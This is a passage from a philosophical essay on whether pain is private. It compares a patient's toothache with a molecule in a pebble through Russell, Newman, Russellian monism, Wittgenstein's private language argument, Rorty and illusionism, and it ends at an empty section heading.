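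Velmans accepts that people have symmetrical access to the light but asymmetrical access to one another's experiences. They all learn about the light by similar means, but each knows what it is like to have their own experiences and learns of other people's only through words and behaviour. He adds that an instrument can measure the intensity of the light but not how bright it looks to someone. If he is right, physicists' evidence also begins with their experiences, so private evidence is not peculiar to the study of consciousness, contrary to what Goff's argument suggests. But physicists use those experiences to learn about something else, which other people can also observe.

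Calling two people's experiences "similar" also raises a difficulty. Velmans holds that two people can never have numerically the same experience, even when they look at the same thing. Raleigh considers a strict form of privacy, on which one person's experience cannot be part of another's consciousness, and argues that there would then be no fact about whether two people's experiences felt alike. Raleigh thinks two aches can feel alike only if both could appear to one subject. It would not help to ask how the dentist would describe the patient's ache if the dentist felt it, since strict privacy makes that impossible too.

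If Raleigh is right, Velmans cannot both explain public observation in terms of similar experiences and hold that experiences are strictly private. A physicalist could reply that two aches are alike if the brain processes are alike, even if no one could compare the aches. But if Márton and Tőzsér are right, a physicalist cannot accept strict privacy.

### What the patient knows and the stone does not

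A person in pain seems to know something just by being in pain, whereas a falling stone does not know that it is falling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* reports that people often think of pains as self-intimating, meaning that anyone who has a pain thereby knows it, and as a source of knowledge that cannot be mistaken. In *Subjectivity as Self-Acquaintance*, Duncan (2018) explains that experience is like something for a subject in terms of the subject's acquaintance with herself, which a stone does not have.

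This is the most serious objection to the parity view, and it is especially awkward for Heil. If being aware of an experience were just being in a state, water would be aware of being liquid. So having an ache must involve something more than being liquid does. The question is whether this addition makes the ache harder for others to know about.

The contrast with a falling stone depends partly on the choice of a stone. A stone cannot know anything, so its ignorance of its own fall is not evidence about whether falls are hidden. Kenny's example of blushing is a fairer comparison. People who blush can feel the heat in their faces without looking in a mirror, which is a way of knowing about the blush that nobody else has. The blush is still not hidden, because everyone else in the room can see the colour.

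Certainty about something does not make it private, either. According to *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency*, Goff holds that people's judgments about their current experience are about as well justified as simple mathematical judgments, and better justified than ordinary perceptual ones. Even if this is true, simple mathematics is open to everyone, so a patient's certainty about an ache is no evidence that other people cannot know about it.

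A defender of the uniqueness view can reply that others see only the colour of the blush and cannot feel its heat, just as they cannot feel the ache. The dentist knows that the tooth aches, but the patient also knows how the ache feels. Tye illustrates Nagel's point with a child born unable to feel pain, who could never know what pain is like. If people can learn how an ache feels only by having one, then the patient's unusual access does exclude people who have never had one.

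Heil replies that there is nothing special about this. To know what an echidna looks like, a person must have come across an echidna, a picture of one, or a creature they know to be similar. The comparison is weak, because what an echidna looks like is already a fact about how it appears to people who can see. Someone blind from birth could still learn what it weighs and eats.

But the example does help the parity view. A person needs to have seen some echidna, though not this particular one, and Tye's child likewise needs to have felt some pain, though not this particular patient's. A dentist who has had toothache already meets that condition, although, as with the molecule, the dentist could be wrong about the particular case.

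So parity still stands as the claim that the ache is no more closed than a molecule to other people much like the patient, even though the patient has a kind of access to the ache that nothing has to a molecule. To refute this claim, someone would need to show that the patient learns something nobody could learn without having that very ache, not just that having an ache is a way of knowing about it. The claim is less secure for creatures that cannot feel pain. Whether pain is closed to them depends on whether a complete description could teach them how it feels. The same question is at issue in the dispute over what Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour, learns when she first sees red.

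## The case that matter is the hidden thing

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the molecule in the pebble was harder to know than a toothache. Physicists can work out a great deal about how the molecule behaves, but on his view they have no idea what it is like in itself, whereas a person with toothache knows the quality of the ache. Defenders of the uniqueness view and the parity view both tend to treat the molecule as the easier case.

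### Structure and pointer readings

Russell's reasons begin with perception. When a mineralogist looks at the pebble, light travels from the stone to the eye, and signals travel along the optic nerve to the brain. Seeing comes at the end of this chain, so the mineralogist's beliefs about the stone are inferences. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) asks how much such inferences can establish. He assumes that different experiences have different causes. Someone who hears a rising scale can therefore infer that the causes of the notes also form a series, but not what those causes are like. Russell concludes that "it is only structure that we can validly infer."

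The astronomer Arthur Eddington reached a similar view by thinking about measurement. He pointed out that when scientists study an elephant, they replace its bulk with readings from calipers and its greyish colour with readings from a photometer. In *The Nature of the Physical World*, Eddington (1928) imagines examining a Mr. X and learning that his brain contains carbon, but writes, "I never discover what carbon really is." In the theory, carbon is a symbol that physicists define by its links to other symbols. Eddington compares the method to a telephone wire, which transmits only what it is built to transmit and so doesn't convey everything about the caller.

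The same goes for the water in the pebble. Physicists often treat the bond between an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom as a tiny spring, and calculate how often it vibrates from the formula

f = (1/2π) √(k/μ)

Here k is the stiffness of the bond, which is how strongly the atoms pull back when the bond stretches by a given amount, and μ is a combination of their masses. A thing's mass is how strongly it resists acceleration. The stiffness depends on electric charges, and physicists describe charge by how charged things attract and repel one another. So every term in the formula concerns what something does. Raman spectroscopy adds one more effect, a change in the wavelength of laser light. On Russell's view, a mineralogist could take such measurements forever without learning what it is that has the mass and the charge.

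The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks Russell exaggerates slightly. In *Real materialism* (2002), he suggests that the arrangement of things in space and time may be part of their intrinsic nature, and that people may know something about it. If so, physicists who measure the distance between two atoms in a molecule have learned a little about what the molecule is in itself.

### What the physiologist sees

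In *Mind and Matter*, Russell (1950) applies the same reasoning to brains. He argues that when a physiologist examines a patient's brain, what the physiologist sees is an event in the physiologist's own mind, at the end of a causal chain that began in the patient's brain. People usually assume that the physiologist is seeing matter while the patient is having thoughts, and they conclude that mind and matter are different things because the two seem so different. But this compares one person's visual experience with another person's thoughts, so it does not show whether the patient's brain differs from the patient's mind.

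This is also a reply to Leibniz. The visitor to the mill finds only parts pushing on one another. But that is how the mill appears to a visitor, and Russell would say it leaves open what the parts are like in themselves.

Russell hypothesizes that the events that make up a living brain include those that make up the mind. He calls this hypothesis "simple and unifying though not demonstrable." A post office directory can list the same people by name or by address. Similarly, psychologists can group an ache with the memories and wishes linked to it, while physicists can group the same ache with the events in nerves and teeth linked to it.

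Russell says that his inferences about the causes of his experiences concern only structure, "except where mental phenomena are concerned." A dentist who has had toothache can therefore infer something about the quality of a patient's ache, but nobody can infer the quality of a molecule. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell ranks beliefs by how certain they can be. Beliefs about his own percepts (the colours, sounds and so on that he is aware of) come first, followed by beliefs about the percepts of people who can communicate with him or who closely resemble people who can. Beliefs about events that nobody perceives come last, along with beliefs about the percepts of any minds on other planets.

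For Russell, the dentist is better placed to know about the ache than about the molecule, which is the opposite of what the uniqueness view requires. This conclusion depends largely on whether the dentist may reason from one person's toothache to another's, and Russell's critics need not accept that inference.

### Strawson's reversal

Philosophers often call the difficulty of explaining why brain activity comes with experience "the hard problem." Strawson, in *Consciousness Isn't a Mystery*, an essay first published in The New York Times in 2016, argues that they have put the difficulty in the wrong place: "The hard problem is not what consciousness is, it's what matter is." In his view, everyone knows what experience is because everyone has it, but nobody knows what matter is, apart from the matter that takes the form of experience.

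Strawson agrees with Leibniz that a visitor to the mill would find nothing to explain a perception, but he thinks Leibniz was wrong to conclude that physical processes could not be conscious. Anyone drawing that conclusion would need to know enough about matter to rule out experience, and physicists have learned nothing that rules it out.

This part of the argument assumes very little. Strawson notes that people can accept it even if they doubt that having an experience teaches them anything about the nature of matter. It also does not depend on Russell's claim about structure. In the London Review of Books, Strawson supposes that physicists do know what charge and spin are in themselves. They would still have found no reason to think that something with charge and spin could not have experiences.

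But removing an objection to physicalism does not by itself support it. If nobody knows what matter is in itself, then nobody knows that it includes experience, and a dualist can appeal to the same ignorance. In *Real materialism*, Strawson assumes from the start that materialism is true and does not try to prove it. The dentist also still cannot explain why certain brain activity goes with an ache and other activity doesn't.

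### Newman's objection

Max Newman, a mathematician who had helped Russell with two chapters of *The Analysis of Matter*, soon found a flaw in the book. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) argues that if people knew only the structure of the physical world, they would know almost nothing about it.

Newman begins by defining sameness of structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group, and join two dots with a line whenever those two people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. This is because each person corresponds to one dot, and two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. It doesn't matter that dots are nothing like people, or that lines are nothing like acquaintance.

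Suppose someone says only that some relation puts three things in order. This is true of any three things. If you list a spoon, the moon and a sneeze, the relation "comes earlier in the list" puts them in order. So the person has told us only that there are three things.

The same trick works for any structure. Suppose a relation S gives a collection B its structure, and another collection, A, has the same number of members. We can pair each member x of A with a different member f(x) of B, and define a relation R so that x has R to y exactly when f(x) has S to f(y). R gives A the same structure as B, and the only fact about A that mattered was how many members it had.

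Newman argues that the problem remains even if physicists are talking only about real relations, not artificial ones. His example uses four objects, but three are enough. If we call the spoon *a*, the moon *β* and the sneeze *γ*, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" really holds between the spoon and each of the others, but not between the moon and the sneeze. The three things therefore have the same structure as a water molecule, in which one atom is bonded to two others that are not bonded to each other. Russell could say that only important relations count, but he would then need a way to tell which relations are important while knowing only their structure.

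Russell conceded at once. In a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness (2012) prints in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, he admitted that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial." He said that he had not really meant them, and that he had always assumed that perceived events can overlap in space and time with unperceived ones and that people can perceive this overlap. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text of the letter, so there is some dispute about how Russell saw the problem.

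In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell used this assumption to repair his view. Grattan-Guinness reports that Russell now held that the relation that orders physical events must be one that people know from experience. He suggested compresence, the relation between two simultaneous parts of one experience. A patient who smells coffee while a tooth aches knows what it is for two events to be compresent. If a physicist says that events in the pebble are compresent, the claim could be false, since a spoon, the moon and a sneeze need not be compresent.

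Newman had already seen the difficulty with such a repair. If Russell allows that people directly know one relation among unperceived events, it is fair to ask why they could not know other things about those events too. It is also unclear whether a relation that people learn from their own experience can hold inside an atom.

Newman's objection therefore refutes the claim that matter is hidden except for its structure, but not the weaker claim that we may know how two events are related, such as that they overlap or that one causes the other, without knowing what either is like. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism?*, note that physicists might know what causes and laws are without defining them by structure, and that this would still leave open what, if anything, has the structure.

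### Putting experience inside matter

Some philosophers think experience is what physicists leave out. Alter and Nagasawa call this family of views Russellian monism and define it by three claims. The first is that the basic properties physicists describe are structural or relational. The second is that other properties underlie these, and their natures are not wholly structural or relational. The third is that at least some of the underlying properties are experiential, or would produce experience when combined in the right way.

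Philip Goff defends a panpsychist version in Oxford University Press's *Are electrons conscious?*. He says neuroscientists describe a part of the brain by what it does and what chemicals it contains. Chemists describe the chemicals by what they do and what particles they contain, and physicists describe the particles by what they do. Goff suggests that experience is the intrinsic nature of at least some of this activity. On this view, the ache is what the brain activity is in itself, rather than something extra that the activity produces.

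Goff then argues that other matter is probably similar. Brains contain the only matter whose intrinsic nature anyone knows, and that nature involves experience. The simplest guess is that the rest of matter involves experience too, including the molecule in the pebble. Goff points out that physicists also value simplicity. They prefer Einstein's special relativity to Lorentz's rival theory, which predicts the same observations, because Einstein's is simpler.

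Eddington had made a similar leap, writing that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff," although he thought it was conscious only here and there. He rejected the name "neutral stuff" because it suggested that people could learn about it by studying either mind or matter, and he thought that only mind gave any access to it. Russell was more careful, saying that nobody could tell whether the physical world outside our heads was like the mental world.

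Russell's caution seems right. People can know matter from within only where there is experience. So even if experience occurred only in brains, all the matter anyone knew from within would still involve experience. That makes brains a poor sample for drawing conclusions about pebbles. Panpsychists also face the combination problem, which is to explain how many tiny minds in a brain could make up the one mind that has a toothache. Goff acknowledges this problem and does not claim that panpsychism solves it.

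If panpsychism were true, experience would no longer be an exception in nature, but it would be no easier to observe. A mineralogist would have no more access to a molecule's experiences than a dentist has to a patient's toothache, and probably less, since the dentist has had a similar experience.

Strawson uses the same ideas to defend a form of physicalism. He treats "physical" as a word like "water" or "iron," which people can use correctly while being badly wrong about the nature of the thing. He is certain that experience exists, and as a physicalist he holds that everything is physical. He concludes that experience is physical and that physicists' descriptions leave something out. In the LRB, he says that simplicity favours the idea that matter is experiential through and through, but he leaves open the possibility that only matter organised as it is in brains has experiences.

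One possible objection is that "physical" no longer excludes anything. Strawson admits in *Real materialism* that his first definition of materialism would include idealism, the view that only mental things exist. He excludes idealism by adding that something non-experiential also exists, but he calls this "at best an assumption."

All these views suppose that the molecule has a nature beyond what it does. When a commenter on Goff's post asked why anyone should believe this, Goff replied that the post had only appealed to intuition, and sketched a fuller argument. If everything were nothing more than its effects on other things, explaining what anything is would either go on forever or go round in a circle. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, whom Alter and Nagasawa cite, argues however that all properties consist in what they dispose things to do. If Shoemaker is right, nothing about the molecule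 is hidden in Russell's sense. Goff's other reply is that experience itself has a nature that no description of causes and effects can capture, but this is convincing only if people know the nature of their experiences.

### Does an ache reveal what it is?

Philosophers use the word "revelation" for the claim that people learn what an experience is, at least in part, by having it and attending to it. Nearly everyone agrees that a patient with a toothache knows how it feels. According to revelation, the patient also learns from feeling it something about what the ache is in itself.

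Strawson's main reason for believing this is that, with experience, "the having is the knowing." Someone who tastes pineapple knows what it is like without having to reflect on it. Strawson accepts that people make many mistakes about their experiences, but thinks none of them threatens this basic knowledge. He also argues in the LRB that experience cannot be an illusion, because seeming to have an experience is already having one.

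Botin (2023), in *Russellian Physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, sets out Goff's case that a person who knows how pain feels knows part of what it is to be in pain. Goff argues that otherwise only scientists could say what pain really consists of, and it would be hard to see why anyone should think neuroscientists had left something out.

Neither argument quite establishes revelation. Strawson's argument shows at most that experiences exist and that people know what they are like. It takes a further step to conclude that people know what experiences are in themselves. Someone can know how water looks and tastes without knowing that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Goff could reply that water is different, because something could look and taste like water without being water, whereas nothing could feel exactly like an ache without being one. That is plausible, but it may establish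 only which states count as aches, not what they are made of. As for the second part of Goff's case, some physicalists would happily leave it to scientists to say what pain is.

Eddington's carbon example also suggests that feeling an ache does not reveal everything about it. He says he could never have discovered the carbon in his own brain by knowing his own mind. He had to learn about it the same way he learned about the carbon in Mr. X. Strawson agrees that people may not know some fundamental things about experience, so he defends only partial revelation.

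Russell does not seem to have thought that having an experience was enough for knowing it. In *Mind and Matter*, he says that merely seeing something "can hardly count as knowledge." He thinks it becomes knowledge when the person reflects on it, and that the possibility of such reflection separates seeing from what happens to stones. The 18th-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant went further. Strawson notes that Kant thought people have access even to their own experiences only as they appear, not as they are in themselves.

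### A problem for physicalists

Botin argues that revelation is a particular problem for physicalists who follow Russell. They say that the intrinsic properties underlying experience are purely physical and not themselves experiences, and that the ache seems different from brain activity only because people do not know these properties. Anyone who knew them could work out by reasoning alone that the brain activity was an ache.

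Botin's argument uses Goff's distinction between three kinds of concept. A transparent concept reveals the whole nature of the thing it refers to, a translucent concept reveals part of it, and an opaque concept reveals none. If the patient's concept of pain is transparent and the ache is physical, the patient should be able to discover by introspection that the ache is a physical state of the brain, but patients cannot do this. If the concept is translucent, the patient should still notice something recognisably physical in the ache, since any part of a purely physical state is physical, but the patient does not. If the concept is opaque, people understand too little about what pain is to deduce that there was an ache, even after learning the intrinsic properties of matter.

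More conventional physicalists can avoid this problem by saying that the patient's concept of pain and the neuroscientist's concept of brain activity pick out the same thing, but that no one could work this out by reasoning alone. On this view, the patient knows something about a physical state without recognising it as physical. Botin argues that Russellian physicalists cannot say this, because they have promised that people who knew enough about matter could make the connection by reasoning.

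This is a serious problem for them, but less so for Strawson, who does not expect physical things to seem physical when people know them from within. If some matter is experiential in its own nature, someone who attends to an ache may be learning about a physical property that feels like an ache. Physicalists who do not want to make experience a basic feature of matter cannot give this answer.

They could give up revelation instead. Botin mentions the philosopher David Papineau as one of the few who accept that experience exists but hold that the concept of pain is opaque. Botin finds this implausible and thinks it concedes too much to those who say that consciousness is an illusion. The position is still consistent, though, and it allows another kind of parity.

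### If both natures are unknown

If having an ache does not reveal what the ache is in itself, its intrinsic nature may be just as unknown as the molecule's. The American philosopher David Lewis gave a general argument that we are ignorant in this way, and called his conclusion "Ramseyan Humility" after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey had shown how to restate a theory without naming the properties it is about. For example, the claim that charge makes two electrons repel each other becomes the claim that some property makes them do so, and does everything else physicists attribute to charge.

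Lewis imagines two such properties trading roles, so that the one that now plays the role of charge plays the role of mass, and vice versa. Each also replaces the other in every particle. Everything would behave exactly as it does now, and the laser would return the same spectrum from the pebble. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, takes the core of Lewis's thesis to be that our evidence can never rule out worlds that differ from ours only in this way. So even a physicist with a complete and correct theory would not know which properties it described.

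The argument assumes that a property could have had different effects, which Shoemaker would deny. It also resembles an old argument for scepticism, as *Three Arguments For Humility* points out. A sceptic says you cannot know you are awake, because a vivid enough dream would give you the same evidence. Many philosophers think people can know things without ruling out every such possibility, and they could say the same about our knowledge of charge.

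Critics also disagree with Lewis about what it takes to know which property something is. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* describes Ann Whittle's argument for a more lenient standard than Lewis's, and defends his strict standard as legitimate too. Neither standard gives any reason to treat experience as a special case. If knowing what a property does is enough, then physicists know what charge is, and a dentist who knows what toothache does to people may know what an ache is in the same way. If more is needed, nobody knows what charge is, and nobody knows what an ache is either, unless revelation is true.

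Lewis saw one possible exception. According to *Ramseyan humility* (Majeed, 2020), it holds only if both revelation is true and all fundamental properties are experiential, as some panpsychists believe. People could then identify at least some fundamental properties by having experiences.

Rae Langton finds a similar humility in Kant. On her reading, when Kant says we cannot know things in themselves, he means we cannot know their intrinsic properties, because we know things only through how they affect us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* explains that Langton does not apply this to every property that people ordinarily call intrinsic. A water molecule's bent shape, for instance, consists in how its atoms are arranged, and physicists can measure it. Her claim concerns only properties that do not consist of structure or causal powers.

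This parity covers only what an ache is in itself, not how it feels. If Lewis and Langton are right and revelation is false, the patient is as ignorant of the ache's intrinsic nature as the dentist is, so the dentist's ignorance of it doesn't come from the ache being someone else's. But the two still learn in different ways how the tooth feels.

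## The case that there is no hidden object to observe

Philosophers debating whether a dentist could observe a patient's ache often think of the ache as an inner object that the patient can inspect and the dentist may be unable to reach. Some philosophers reject this picture because they think it misdescribes how words like "pain" work. Others argue that privacy is only a custom of speech, which better science could change, and still others that introspection misleads people about their own experiences.

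### The beetle in the box

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who claims to know what pain is only from his own case. Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, or things that kept changing, and some might be empty. If these people still used the word "beetle" with one another, Wittgenstein argues, it could not be a name for the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is", because they would use the word in the same way whatever was there.

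Nobody has looked into the pocket in the pebble either, but anyone with a suitable laser could check a mineralogist's claim that it holds water, and might find the claim wrong, whereas nobody could ever check a claim about someone else's beetle.

Wittgenstein suggests that children learn the word "pain" when they get hurt and cry, and adults teach them to use words in place of crying. Adults can do this because they can see that the child is hurt, so the word's meaning involves other people from the start. He says that, as people normally use the word "know", others very often know when he is in pain. He also remarks that it is hard to imagine a stone having sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes when one looks at a wriggling fly.

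He compares the statement "Sensations are private" to "One plays patience by oneself". A game with two players would not count as patience, so nobody had to learn that it has only one player by watching people play. Similarly, someone who says that nobody else can have their toothache may only be stating how people count toothaches. Ayer's remark that it is no accident that one is not someone else would then express a rule of language, not evidence of a barrier between people.

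### A diary that only one person could understand

Wittgenstein also asks whether someone could have a language for sensations that nobody else could understand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, a diary in secret code would not count, because someone might crack the code. The words would have to refer to things that only the speaker could know.

Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" on every day that a certain sensation occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in ordinary words, since other people could then understand it, so the diarist tries to give it meaning by concentrating on the sensation while writing the letter. A week later the diarist has a sensation and writes "S" again. This entry can be correct only if there is a difference between being the same sensation and only seeming the same. But the diarist can only go by how it seems, so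 whatever seems right will count as right. Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'right'."

In his view, remembering the earlier sensation does not help. Someone who is unsure when a train leaves may picture a page of the timetable, but this confirms the time only because the picture could itself be correct or incorrect. Using one private memory to confirm another is like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

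Many critics have objected that people also rely on memory when they talk about trains, so the argument would undermine ordinary language too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein's concern was that "S" has no meaning yet for the diarist to remember or forget, not that the diarist's memory might be bad. If "S" just means whatever sensation the diarist is having now, the entry could never be false, and so it states no fact.

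Philosophers still disagree about whether the diary argument works. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that it is not cogent, citing among other reasons languages that only one person happens to understand. A castaway who names the plants on an island has nobody to correct mistakes, yet the names seem to mean something. Wittgenstein's defenders can answer that a rescuer could learn the names and point out a mistake, whereas nobody else could learn "S".

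Wittgenstein then gives "S" a use. The diarist discovers that a gauge shows a rise in blood pressure whenever the sensation occurs, and can then report the rise without the gauge. The entry is now useful because it is connected with something other people can check. As long as "S" coincides with a rise in blood pressure, it no longer matters whether the diarist has recognised the private sensation correctly.

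### Why this does not deny pain

Wittgenstein imagines a critic who accuses him of concluding that the sensation is nothing. He answers, "It is not a something, but not a nothing either!" He says no difference could be greater than the one between groaning in pain and groaning without it. He rejects the assumption that "pain" must work as "table" does, by naming an object. If a patient's word "pain" named something that only the patient could check, it would be like "S", and the dentist could not understand it. Since dentists do understand it, it must get its meaning in some other way.

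This conclusion is about language, so a defender of the uniqueness view can accept much of it. Even if people learn the word "pain" through crying and comforting, the ache may still have a felt quality that only the patient is aware of. The beetle comparison also leaves out pain's effect on behavior. Emptying everyone's box would change nothing that people said or did, whereas a patient whose ache stops also stops groaning. A physicalist can therefore say that "pain" refers to whatever inner state usually makes people groan, and that neuroscientists can find out what that state is.

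Wittgenstein thinks philosophers go wrong when they start talking about mental "processes and states" and leave their nature for later investigation. That step seems less harmful than he believes, since people talked about water long before anyone knew what it was made of.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) goes further, suggesting that someone who properly understood Wittgenstein's remarks would see the hard problem as illusory and fall into "a kind of post-reflective silence". But people who still think an account of the brain leaves out how an ache feels will want to know why they are wrong.

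### Rorty's demons

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that the privacy of pain might not last. In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), he imagines a tribe that blames illness on demons. After eating mushrooms, its witch-doctors see a fat red demon near anyone with pneumonia. Visitors tell them that germs cause pneumonia and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A witch-doctor replies that the visitors have shown only that demons turn up wherever germs do. The visitors may be unable to show that the demon theory makes any false predictions, but they can say that medicine is simpler without demons, because no one then has to explain why only witch-doctors see them or why germs could not cause disease alone.

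Rorty argues that scientists might one day treat sensations in the same way. They could say that people who said "I'm in pain" had been reporting the stimulation of certain nerve fibres all along. He doubts that anyone would give up the word "pain", because doing so would be very inconvenient. People likewise still talk about tables after learning that tables are clouds of molecules.

The visitors who deny that demons exist can say that the witch-doctors saw something in their minds instead, but this explanation doesn't work for pain, which is already in the mind. Rorty must therefore claim that people can report on their own brains without knowing it, and he sees no reason why they couldn't.

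The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that brain processes are public whereas pains are private. He argued that no instrument, however good, could ever show a patient to be mistaken about being in pain. Rorty replied with a story set at a time when scientists can explain every known fact about sensations by laws about the brain. A man called Jones burns himself and winces, and a machine records the brain process that has always gone with pain, but he sincerely believes that he is not in pain.

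Baier would say that Jones must be right about whether he is in pain, provided he knows what "pain" means. But suppose Jones says he feels something quite unlike the prick of a pin. He may have an unusual sensation, or he may never have learned that "pain" covers burns. Rorty thinks we can settle which only by checking how well his reports fit with everyone else's and with the science. It is more likely that one man is misusing a word than that a well-tested theory is wrong, though the theory would be in doubt if many people gave reports like his.

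Rorty also imagines children who learn the word "pain" from a portable machine that murmurs it whenever the relevant brain process occurs. In time, adults might treat the machine as the standard. They could then tell a sincere speaker, "You do not yet understand what pain is." People would still never be "mistaken" about their pains, but others would regularly overrule them.

This is a good argument that a patient's authority depends partly on other people, who must first accept that the patient understands the words. It is less convincing as an argument that nothing is private. If Jones felt nothing, an agreement to call him "in pain" would not make his hand hurt. Rorty could answer that this assumes Jones is aware of his feelings independently of the words he has learned. He thinks Wittgenstein and his followers had already refuted that idea, but he doesn't argue for this himself, and anyone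 who thinks an infant can be aware of a toothache before it learns any words will disagree.

### Reports as public data

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to study experience without deciding in advance whether people have private qualities to report. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, describes Dennett's story of a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Visiting anthropologists record what the tribe says about him and stay neutral about what lies behind the stories. A scientist can do the same with a patient who reports an ache, recording that the patient describes it as throbbing, private and impossible to put into words, and then looking for whatever in the brain makes the patient say so. Anyone can check these data, because anyone can hear the patient. On this approach, there are no further private data of the kind Goff's argument needs.

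*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) asks what first-person reports are evidence of, if not the qualities people describe. Frankish's answer is that they give clues to what is happening in the brain. A patient who says an ache comes and goes may be right about the timing of some brain process, even if nothing in the brain is impossible to describe.

Dennett also argued that the idea of private qualities is confused. People often fail to notice that part of a picture keeps changing colour if something briefly interrupts their view between versions. Frankish, in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), sets out the dilemma that Dennett draws from this. If the private colour quality changed before the person noticed, such qualities can change without the person knowing, and the person is a poor authority on them. If it changed only once the person noticed, such qualities seem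 to depend on what the person judges.

Goff could say that the quality did change, since he claims no certainty about the details of experience.

### Illusionism

Frankish thinks it is not enough to tell people to stop talking about private qualities. He compares that advice to a comedy sketch in which a psychiatrist's only treatment is to say "Stop it!" Illusionists try to explain why people believe in these qualities.

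Suppose someone seems to move objects by thought alone. Frankish says we could revise physics to allow for this, look for a known force that explains it, or look for the trick. He recommends looking for the trick in the case of consciousness. On his view, a toothache is a brain state with many complicated physical properties, and introspection misrepresents them as one simple felt quality.

He illustrates this with an object built by the psychologist Richard Gregory. It looks ungainly from most angles, but from one angle it looks like an impossible solid triangle. If an ache is like this, a dentist who examines the patient's brain and finds nothing like an ache hasn't missed anything, because it is the patient who has the misleading view. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can walk round to the angle where the object looks like a triangle, but the dentist can't do the same with the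 patient's brain.

Illusionists accept that people have toothaches and that toothaches are bad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the supposed illusion as a layer of felt quality beyond the pains and perceptions that a physical account can explain. Frankish compares talk about this layer to a theatregoer's remark that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. The remark makes sense even though there was no anguish on the stage. He thinks most people are like theatregoers who take the play for real.

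He argues that if scientists could fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, the belief would be no evidence that UFOs exist. Many philosophers, including some who reject physicalism, accept that brain processes can explain everything people say about their experiences. If they are right, then by the same reasoning, what people say is no evidence of non-physical qualities.

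But this works only if the qualities don't help cause what people say. On the panpsychist view that Goff defends in *Putting Consciousness First*, experience does the causing. Frankish replies that such a theory predicts nothing new about how physical things behave, and so is of no use to scientists. That is a reason to prefer a simpler theory, but it doesn't show that Goff's is false.

Illusionists also have much left to explain. Frankish admits that they can offer only vague sketches of how the illusion arises. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) objects that they must still explain why only some neural structures produce it. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) traces our puzzlement about consciousness to an inflated expectation that other people, or we ourselves, could understand us perfectly. This might explain why people find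 experience mysterious, but it is harder to see how it would explain why a toothache seems so vivid. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, adds that illusionists should be able to explain why their view strikes most people as absurd. People find it hard even to imagine that their aches have no felt quality, though they readily accept that a triangle in a drawing may be impossible.

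### How certain is an ache?

Many critics think illusionism refutes itself. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chalmers and others object that being under the impression that one is in pain is already an experience. Strawson denies that experience could be an illusion for much the same reason.

Frankish answers that "seeming" can mean two things. If seeming to ache means having a state that feels like an ache, then it is the same as aching. But illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a certain felt quality, and it can do this without having any such quality, just as a novel can describe a fire without being hot. His critics reply that a toothache is nothing like a description, which Frankish says is the point in dispute. The critics' premise is that the appearance and the reality of felt qualities are the same. Beghetto calls this premise "No-Gap"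 in *The Realist Dilemma* and argues that refuting illusionism is harder than most of the critics suppose.

Goff replies mainly by appealing to certainty, as he does against Rovelli in *Putting Consciousness First*. If people are surer of felt qualities than of any scientific fact, then any scientific argument that those qualities don't exist must rest on premises less certain than the qualities themselves.

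Illusionists accept that patients with toothache are in pain. They deny only that pain has the kind of quality Goff describes, so this reply is much weaker against them than against someone who denied that teeth hurt. Frankish argues that nobody could be certain of such a quality if they learned of it through a causal process, because any causal process can go wrong. To be certain, the patient would have to be directly acquainted with the quality, with no causal process in between. Yet to think about the ache, remember it or tell the dentist about it, the patient's brain must represent it, and representations can be wrong. So even if direct acquaintance gave certainty, the patient could not pass that certainty on to the dentist or even use it in thinking.

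The argument assumes that people can be aware of their experiences only by representing them. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin rejects this assumption and suggests that being in pain and being aware of it may be the same thing, in which case the awareness could not misrepresent the pain. Frankish cannot see how a physical state could reveal itself to a physical system in this way, but he admits that the disagreement is "close to bedrock".

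Neither side can prove its premise to the other. Those who believe in felt qualities hold that having an experience is enough to know that one has it, but they defend this by appealing to the very awareness that illusionists distrust. Illusionists hold that all such awareness depends on fallible representations, but they argue for this mainly from a physicalist theory of the mind that their opponents think is incomplete.

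Goff (2016), in *Is realism about consciousness compatible with a scientifically respectable world view?*, argues that consciousness adds to what science tells us without contradicting it, and that this is a problem only if our introspective reasons for believing in consciousness are faulty. The unnoticed colour changes are evidence that people can be wrong about how much they see, but they do not by themselves show that people are wrong about having felt qualities at all.

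Goff also asks why consciousness must be certain to count as data when other scientific data are not certain. Frankish accepts the point and replies that a good enough theory could then overturn the data. That seems right, but illusionists do not yet have a detailed theory, and people need a strong reason to give up something that seems as obvious as the felt quality of an ache.

### Is there a middle position?

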